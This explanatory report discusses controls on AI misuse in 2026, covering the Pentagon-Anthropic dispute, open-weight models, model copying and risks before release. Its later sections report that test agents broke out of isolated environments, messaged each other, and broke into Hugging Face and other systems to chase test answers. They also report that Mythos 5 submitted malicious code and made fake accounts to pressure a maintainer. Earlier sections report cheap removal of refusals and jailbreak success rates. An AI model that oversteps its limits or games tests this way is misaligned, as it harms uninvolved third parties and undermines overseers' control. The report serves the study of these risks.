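A provider that serves all 10,000 companies has more reason to act. If each disaster cost it $1 billion in lawsuits and lost business, halving the risk would be worth $500 million a year to the provider, compared with $25 million to its customers combined. This is one reason to expect providers to take catastrophic misuse more seriously than buyers do.

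But the provider would still drop the control if keeping it meant losing more than $500 million a year in profit to a rival without one, and society would lose $5 billion a year as a result. If every provider had to adopt the control, customers couldn't switch to one without it, and the provider would avoid most of that loss. Anthropic described this problem when it worried that its competitors might not follow its retention rule.

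Reputation narrows the gap somewhat. If the scandal after a disaster would cost the buyer another $200 million in lost customers, its expected loss rises from $5,000 a year to $25,000, which is still only a fortieth of society's expected loss. The public also has to blame the right company, and it might be impossible to identify if the attacker used several models or a model with no stored records.

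Liability could in principle close the gap, since a buyer that had to pay for all the damage would value the control as highly as society does. The liability caps in software suppliers' contracts don't usually bind people outside the contract, who can sue for the harm they suffer. But those people would have to prove that the AI system caused the harm and that someone was at fault. And a company with $500 million in assets can't pay $10 billion, so even if it were certain to be held liable, avoiding the risk would be worth only $50,000 a year to it.

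Investors face the same limit, because shareholders can lose only what they invested. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The share price reflects very little of such a harm, since most of the loss would fall on people other than shareholders.

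Insurers can turn a distant risk into a yearly expense. If the yearly risk of disaster is 1 in 10,000 and an insurer covers the buyer for $500 million, the expected payout is $50,000 a year. The insurer could offer a discount of up to $25,000 to a company that installs the control, but that still wouldn't cover a control costing $100,000. The policy is also hard to price. An insurer that covered 1,000 such companies for ten years would have about a 37% chance of seeing no disaster (0.9999^10,000), so a clean record would do little to show whether the true risk was 1 in 10,000 or much lower. That uncertainty may be part of why some insurers have moved to exclude AI claims.

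These counterweights work much better for ordinary losses than for rare disasters that hurt third parties, where a missing control matters most. When an agent pays the wrong supplier, for example, the buyer bears most of the cost, and insurers can learn from thousands of similar claims.

### The Pentagon rejects two limits

A government can put much more pressure on a provider than a bank can, because it can punish the provider as well as stop buying. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for commercial customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

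Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban and could rely only on the contract. It couldn't see the military's prompts, and once a model was running on the Pentagon's systems, it couldn't change the model or shut it off. It also couldn't use the controls it uses on other customers, such as blocking a request or suspending an account.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for new terms allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

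On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it didn't, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a legal category meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security and forced it to supply Claude without the limits.

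Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the label and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 4 March, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Officials still privately wanted Claude, and the military was using it extensively in the Iran war, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

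OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called Michael on 25 February and had a rough framework within a day. OpenAI (2026) listed three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It said the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

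OpenAI has a looser contract with the Pentagon than Anthropic had, but it has some ability to detect breaches, which Anthropic lacked. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a clause that lets the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had refused. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud with its own safety software and classifiers, and says it can check for itself that nobody crosses its red lines.

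It's hard to say which approach is better. A classifier may struggle to tell lawful intelligence work from mass surveillance when the individual requests look alike, and if it blocked something lawful, the Pentagon would have the same complaint it had about Anthropic. OpenAI also argues that keeping its models in the cloud rules out autonomous weapons, because those would need a model on the device. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had considered that solution and found it inadequate. A model in a distant data centre can still make decisions for a weapon on the battlefield if the connection holds.

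The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts, which disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the first designation in March. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. Lin found no evidence that the company could or would sabotage its models. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier, but it couldn't use the designation to punish Anthropic.

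The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. considered the second designation, made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. In April it declined to suspend the designation, weighing what it saw as a contained financial harm to one company against interference with the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision and no violation of the Constitution.

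Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in November. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems for now, but Lin's ruling removed the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

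The Pentagon didn't wait for the courts before changing suppliers. In June, Michael said the department had finished about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, including OpenAI and Google, with little disruption, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of the two uses but couldn't stop the Pentagon from seeking them elsewhere. This is another case of displacement, with a government as the customer. But the refusal made the dispute public, and it may be one reason OpenAI felt it had to publish its own red lines.

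There is a serious argument for the Pentagon's objection. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty about operations if it reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander can't plan around a tool if a company might object to how it is used. Voters can also remove a government, at least in principle, but they have no say over Anthropic's usage policy. These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but they don't justify trying to cut Anthropic off from every business that works with the military.

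The limits would be more secure in law. If Congress banned mass surveillance with AI, the Pentagon could not escape the ban by changing suppliers. A private limit on a state depends on the provider's willingness to lose the contract and perhaps much more, and a provider smaller than Anthropic might well have signed. Anthropic told the appeals court that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It also warned investors in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

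The same administration pushed in the other direction in June, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable because its safeguards seemed too weak. Officials wanted tighter controls on public use of the company's models and looser controls on military use. Both demands may be reasonable, but they show that government pressure doesn't consistently strengthen private controls.

### Voluntary promises

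Companies have also made safety promises to the public that customers don't pay for and courts don't enforce. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored the companies on eight commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, applying a detailed rubric to only what each company had made public. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting weights was 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero.

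The method counts anything a company does in secret as not done. This matters most for security, where companies have good reasons to keep details from thieves, so the 17% security score probably understates what they do. The scores are a better guide to how much outsiders can check than to what companies do. A company can easily break a promise without hurting its reputation if nobody outside can verify it.

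Companies made a more specific promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish frameworks describing which dangers would make them hold back a model and what safeguards they would add. By the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty companies that had signed had such a framework, by METR's count. The companies write these documents themselves and can revise them.

Anthropic made a large revision to its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, in the same week that it refused the Pentagon's terms. Since 2023, the policy had promised that the company would pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The third version dropped that unconditional promise and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set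 the pace. The new version also added regular public risk reports.

Anthropic's argument may well be right, but it also means that the old promise was weakest under intense competition, when people would most want to rely on it. OpenAI had made a similar allowance in 2025, saying it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Its conditions included first confirming that the risks had changed and publicly announcing the adjustment.

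Companies sometimes hold back even when no rule requires it. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some work on training new models because of safety concerns, Axios reported. Anthropic said it saw no current need to do the same.

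## Models that providers no longer control

A company can hold a model back only while nobody else has the weights. In August 2026 Zhipu, a Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking abilities. It delayed publishing the weights for about two weeks to work on safety. Meanwhile, it let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Once it published the weights, Zhipu had no more control over existing copies of GLM-5.3 than anyone else.

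### What happens to each control

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the loss of control as permanent because anyone can copy the weights, share them and run them on private machines.

| Control | After the weights are out |
|---|---|
| Account checks and tiered access | Nobody needs an account |
| Usage policy | A licence may forbid some uses, but the developer rarely learns who breaks it |
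| Safety classifiers | Whoever runs the model can leave them off |
| Trained refusals | They come with the weights, but further training can remove them |
| Monitoring | Only the person running the model has any records |
| Suspension and withdrawal | The developer can stop offering the download, but existing copies keep working |

Removing these models' refusals is cheap enough for a small criminal gang to afford. Testers cut GLM-5.3's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400, according to a congressional report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,200.

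Many attackers wouldn't even need to retrain the model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's protected models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. But AISI found something similar in another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task but complied when testers asked again.

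### How long a head start lasts

Providers restrict a dangerous model partly to give defenders a head start, which ends when someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* have all estimated how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

| Source | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
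| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on long simulated attacks |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |

The hacking gap seems to have narrowed, since AISI measured six to ten months for models released in most of 2025. The true gap may be longer than the table's figures, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

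Open models can catch up faster on a single dangerous skill. Anthropic tested whether GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview could build complete exploits for known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. On a second set of 100 tasks, they scored 4% and 6%, while Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, scored zero. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview less than six months earlier. The newer Mythos 5 was still well ahead, scoring 78.0% on a test of exploit-building compared with 54.4% for GLM-5.3, according to Z.ai's own figures, which the reporters Baptista and Chen relayed in August.

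A short lag hurts defenders disproportionately because they need time to repair each flaw after finding it. Suppose the companies that write the bank's software use a restricted model to look for flaws, and each flaw takes three months to repair and install everywhere. If an equally capable open model arrives after ten months, they will have fixed everything they found in the first seven. If it arrives after five months, they will have fixed only what they found in the first two, so halving the lag cuts their useful search time by more than two-thirds. Members of Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, but the head start helped only where people repaired the flaw before an attacker could find it.

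Security fixes can also help attackers. Firefox's developers publish a fix in the browser's open-source code before the update reaches users, and anyone who studies the fix can work out the flaw. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each.

So far there is less sign of damage than these tests might suggest. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to the model by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence, but an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no logs with a provider, so investigators may never learn which model the attacker used.

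Attackers already use open models. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) describe breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. According to the public reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

### What the Kimi comparison shows

Anthropic's main argument against the June order to restrict Fable 5 was that weaker models could do the same things. It listed eight that could write the same exploit Fable had written for Amazon's researchers. Some of them, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, also found the same vulnerabilities.

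Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the most important of the eight models here because only its weights are open. OpenAI could close an attacker's GPT-5.5 account, but nobody can revoke a downloaded copy of Kimi. Withdrawing Fable therefore couldn't keep the ability to do these particular tasks from anyone prepared to run Kimi.

Anthropic's test doesn't show whether attackers switched to other models. The earlier displacement calculation depends on the share of blocked harmful use that continues elsewhere. The test suggests that this share could have been close to 100%, but some attackers might not have bothered to switch, or might not have known that Kimi would work. Anthropic also doesn't give success rates for the weaker models, and a model that finds a flaw once in 50 tries is a much worse substitute than one that finds it every time.

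The comparison also covers only what Amazon's technique unlocked, which by Anthropic's account included none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. Open models could not match those abilities in June. Even Moonshot's later Kimi K3, which US and British government testers tried on 41 exploit tasks in July, never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. An attacker shut out of Mythos in July had no comparable open model to use, but by September GLM-5.3 could replace at least the Preview version of Mythos for some of this work.

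### When the buyer runs the model

Most people who download these models are not attackers. American companies use them because they are cheap, easy to adapt and good enough, as the Republican chairs of the two House committees acknowledge in their November report. According to the report, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the previous year. Downloads don't measure use, since an engineer's brief test and a service with millions of customers may each need only one.

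The report's three case studies are more informative. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the details:

- **Airbnb** runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.
- **DoorDash** has deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. It thinks replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could take six months, but it could drop most of the others almost immediately.
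- **Anysphere**, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot. Outsiders learned this only when an independent developer identified the model underneath.

The committees chose these three companies, so these examples can't show how common the practice is. Airbnb says it relies overwhelmingly on American models, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

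For a buyer like the bank, the case for open weights is strong. If its payment agent ran on a downloaded model, no outside company would need to store its suppliers' account details, so the dispute over 30-day records wouldn't arise. Nobody could change the model without telling the bank, so its 500 test invoices would stay a fair check as long as it kept the same version and settings. A bank using a downloaded model in June would also have kept its agent through the 19 days when Fable was unavailable.

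Open weights help defenders and researchers too. AISI needs access to weights for some of its safety research. When OpenAI's test agents escaped their environment and broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies that attackers adapt faster. A hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Both could be right, since Hugging Face has far more AI engineers than a hospital does.

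The bank would have to do all the safety work itself, though, including running its own filters and monitoring for employees who misuse the model. If someone discovered a new way to trick GLM-5.3 into approving forged invoices, no provider would see the trick spreading among customers and quickly block it, and the frozen model would remain vulnerable.

This work can easily cost more than the bank saves. AISI's simulated attacks each used 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. At the developers' advertised prices, one run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Moving a billion tokens a month from Opus to DeepSeek would therefore save about $840. A security engineer on $150,000 a year costs $12,500 a month, so the bank would need to process roughly 15 billion tokens a month to save enough to pay for one. These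 figures would change if the bank ran the model on its own servers, but the extra staff make most sense for a company with Airbnb's volume.

The bank also couldn't be sure what it had downloaded. Hosting a Chinese model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, as the House committees acknowledge, but it doesn't prevent the model from writing insecure code into the bank's app. The committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. In a letter reported by Semafor, Senator Tom Cotton warns that open models may contain deliberate backdoors. He also warns that audits offer only limited assurance, a concern that applies to models from any country.

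The chairs make 12 recommendations, which include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing American open-weight models that can compete. They don't propose a general ban on companies using Chinese models. They also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Even a careful buyer needs something like it, because a bank that had banned Chinese models could have bought Cursor without realising that Composer 2 was built on one.

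### Who could still refuse

A published model often runs on a computer that someone other than the user owns. A cloud company that offers such a model as a ready-made service handles every request, so it can run classifiers and close accounts much as the model's developer could have. One that only rents out machines usually knows who is paying and how much computing they use, but not what the model is writing.

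That makes customer checks important. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim that the US government should require computing providers to identify customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks must identify theirs. This suits training, where a few large customers book a lot of hardware for a long time, much better than everyday use of a model, which involves a great many small requests, many of them from software. A cloud company that looked only for unusual spending would probably miss an attacker, since Epoch AI's Firefox exploits cost about $1,000 each, while DoorDash didn't count a model as a serious deployment until it had cost $5,000.

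Cloud checks would also miss anyone with their own hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the performance of the best models within a year or less. If that holds, cloud checks give perhaps another few months of protection after the largest open models catch up with the best models. A government can run the largest open models on its own hardware without waiting for smaller ones to improve. One Chinese military project described in the House report called for models from four developers to run on a network cut off from the internet, where no foreign cloud company could interfere.

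Distribution platforms such as Hugging Face could refuse to carry a dangerous model. This would put off casual users and make the model harder to find, but people who already had it could share it elsewhere. Platforms could also require uploaders to say which model they started from. This would help buyers avoid the surprise that Cursor's customers had, although uploaders could still lie about the model's origin.

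Marketplaces that resell access to many providers' models could pass on each customer's identity so that providers could link suspicious requests. US security agencies found that some resellers instead automatically obscure information about their users, which has helped Chinese developers copy American models.

### Copying and theft

Developers can copy much of a model's ability without its weights by training their own model on its answers. A September 2026 advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuses six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, of doing this through millions of requests since late 2024. The agencies say the companies bought subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams, and also sent requests through a grey market of intermediaries. They also say the companies' software switched to another route when a provider blocked one.

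The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable went on sale on 9 June and was then unavailable for 19 days, and government testers were already examining K3 in July, so Moonshot can have had only a few weeks to collect the data. Anthropic was trying to block this kind of copying at the time. If the allegation is true, account checks and classifiers failed quickly against a well-funded company.

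However, the advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, although Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025. The agencies also go beyond saying that copying happened and call it the core of these companies' development, but the public evidence doesn't settle how much of their progress it explains.

Copying a model requires access to it, so outsiders find it much harder to copy a model limited to a few dozen vetted users than one on public sale. A restricted release may therefore delay copying as well as protect people in the meantime.

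The agencies advise providers to share information about suspicious accounts, which could expose a campaign spread over several companies. They also suggest subtly altering answers to suspected copiers to make the data less valuable. This could mislead honest researchers in the same way as the hidden limit for which Anthropic apologised in June. A Republican bill described in Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) would instead target the copiers directly, by having the government identify them and consider sanctions.

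Theft of the weights would be worse, because the thief would get the whole model with no lag. The thief might also get an internal version that never refuses requests. Defenders know that attackers have access to a published model, but a victim might not notice a theft for months. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that US agencies hadn't kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. No theft of a leading model's weights seems to have become public so far, but both the thief and the victim would have reasons to keep quiet.

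### Rules that stop at the border

Published weights also weaken laws on how developers build models. A country can require its own developers to test models for dangerous abilities, but companies and criminals there can download a model whose developer faced no such requirement. If domestic rules delayed American models or raised their prices, more buyers might do as DoorDash did, and the rules would cover a smaller share of the models people use.

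How much a national rule can achieve depends partly on how foreign developers make progress. Suppose the United States kept a dangerous model off the market. If Chinese companies could build an equivalent on their own and publish it six months later, the rule would delay the release of such a model by about six months. But if they depend on copying American models as heavily as the security agencies believe, they would have nothing to copy, and the delay could be much longer than the present lag suggests.

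## Risks that arise before a model reaches customers

Keeping a dangerous model off the market prevents only the harm that customers would do with it. The developer still has the model and usually uses it internally. An employee may misuse it, or a thief may steal its weights. The model may also reach outside systems during a test, speed up work on its successors, or produce knowledge that is dangerous in itself. All of this can happen without a sale, so a provider's checks on customers and a bank's payment limits don't apply.

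### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of the intrusion to an internal research model that the company never planned to sell. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the test on isolated machines with no direct internet access. It also ran the models with fewer safeguards than the versions customers use, to measure the most they could do.

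OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no known solution. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up. They found flaws in an internal service, used the service to reach the internet and leave one another messages, and then searched other companies' systems for the answers. Of the tasks they discussed in those messages, 93% were among the 198 that had never been solved. Much of this effort didn't even help them cheat, because most of the agents already had the right answer. Some had read a published version of the test and kept going to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version didn't include.

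The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied private test data from the site into a public dataset. Other agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI (2026) added in an update to its first disclosure that the agents had used exposed login details for four accounts at four other services. The company found no effect on its customers' data. It deactivated and encrypted the research model and paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of training, on the models it was preparing for release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

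OpenAI missed chances to stop the agents before its security alert. An internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the internal service, but the managers who handled the outage didn't know how significant the messages were. Engineers rebuilt the service, and the agents were online again by 8 July. Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert. OpenAI went public two days after the alert.

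Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar cases, in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems without permission during tests. One outside partner had built all the tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the model connected. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and staff found the fourth while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious, and notified everyone affected.

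Britain's AISI had deliberately turned on internet access for its cyber tests. In the most serious case in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. Mythos 5 went beyond the test's limits in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, counts 19 such actions across 122 attempts on two challenges. OpenAI attributes two of them to GPT-5.6 Sol and notes that AISI hadn't told the agents how they could use the internet. AISI accepts that this may have contributed.

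AISI no longer enables internet access by default. It is adding live monitoring and finer network controls, and it has searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Vetted customers already had Mythos 5 by then, but they played no part in the test.

| Tester | When the agents acted | When the tester noticed | When it told the public |
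|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May to July | Early signs in late May; security alert on 19 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic | One case in January; dates of the others not stated | Three cases by 30 July; the January case in August | 30 July for three cases; the fourth by 9 September |
| AISI | 25–28 July | July | 4 August |

All three disclosed the problem fairly soon after they understood it, but the two companies could take months to notice it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who thinks people have wrongly lumped together several different failures, though in his view nobody was monitoring the tests in any of them. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn considers AISI's experiment reasonable but agrees that monitoring designed for it should have been running from the start.

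Testers can't give a model every safeguard that customers get, because a classifier that blocks hacking would prevent them from measuring how well the model can hack. But monitoring can leave the model's abilities intact and stop a run only when the agent goes somewhere it shouldn't. Neither Hugging Face nor the software maintainer had agreed to take part in a test, so they depended on the tester to monitor the agent and stop it.

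### Employees with fewer restrictions

A customer who wants help with a cyberattack has to get past trained refusals, classifiers and account checks, but an employee of the developer may have access to a "helpful-only" model without these safeguards. Kwon and Casper add that some employees can rewrite an internal system's standing instructions or connect it to other tools. Someone with those permissions could turn the system towards a harmful goal, deliberately or through a badly written prompt. No serious case of deliberate misuse seems to have become public, though outsiders would be unlikely to hear about one.

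The risk of insider misuse depends heavily on how many employees have access. Suppose, for illustration, that each employee has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of seriously misusing an unrestricted model. If 2,000 employees can use it, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 18% (1 − 0.9999^2,000). With 100 employees, it is about 1%. Reducing the number of accounts would also lower the risk of an attacker stealing an employee's login.

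Limits on individual employees don't help if managers are the ones misusing the model. Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that uses a highly capable system to analyse users' emotional responses and social connections to keep them on its service longer. A business customer that did something like this might break the provider's usage policy, but that policy is a contract with customers and places no such limit on the provider itself.

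### Models that help build their successors

A developer can use a new model for AI research long before it sells the model. To find out how much this helps, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) says the comparison is with Anthropic's pace a year earlier.

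METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help. But the estimate of its current pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may overstate progress on messier work.

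The companies' own estimates are harder to interpret. In July, METR (2026) collected self-reported productivity gains of about 2 times from one of its own reports and 4 times from Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview. Anthropic also reported that the model had increased the code its staff merged eightfold. Research may have sped up by less than that, because a researcher may still spend most of the week waiting for experiments or deciding which ones to run.

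In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with these figures, but readers could easily have taken it to mean a much lower one.

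OpenAI has released a different kind of evidence. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning. For each small piece of text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next, then:

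log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

OpenAI measured the log-perplexity of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Lower log-perplexity means better predictions. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times faster. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the right answer rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

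These figures show that OpenAI's pretraining improved faster, but not that AI caused the speedup. gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and it may have fixed the problem and then benefited from two years of human research at once. The measure also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out, so it could miss much of what makes a model useful or dangerous.

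*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running LessWrong thread, includes a similar argument about Anthropic in a comment on the METR study. The comment notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Both companies may have had the same one-time gain from reinforcement learning. This is a serious alternative to METR's 80% estimate, but outsiders can't do much to settle the matter because so much of METR's evidence is redacted.

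Faster AI progress puts pressure on outside controls whatever its cause, though the cause matters for predicting what happens next, because research that AI speeds up could keep accelerating as the models improve. Suppose an insurer or regulator needs six months to understand a new model and update its rules. If progress doubles in speed, the developer would make what used to be a year's progress in that time. A law that takes 24 months to pass would arrive after the equivalent of four years' progress, and legislators would need to finish it in 12 months to be no further behind than before.

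Customers also see models late. If a company uses a model for four months before selling it, a customer's first trial shows what the company could do four months earlier. If AI progress has doubled in speed, that delay equals eight months of progress at the old pace. Kaplan argues that AI developers must not allow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems, without human oversight. Customers can't provide that oversight, because most of the rounds may happen before a model goes on sale.

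### Weaknesses in the internet's encryption

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about a discovery that had consequences even though the models involved had not been released. While testing these models, each company's researchers had independently found flaws in some of the encryption methods that internet security depends on. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they have existed as long as the methods have. According to the companies, the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

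The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also moving their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. No customer took part in the discovery or in these decisions.

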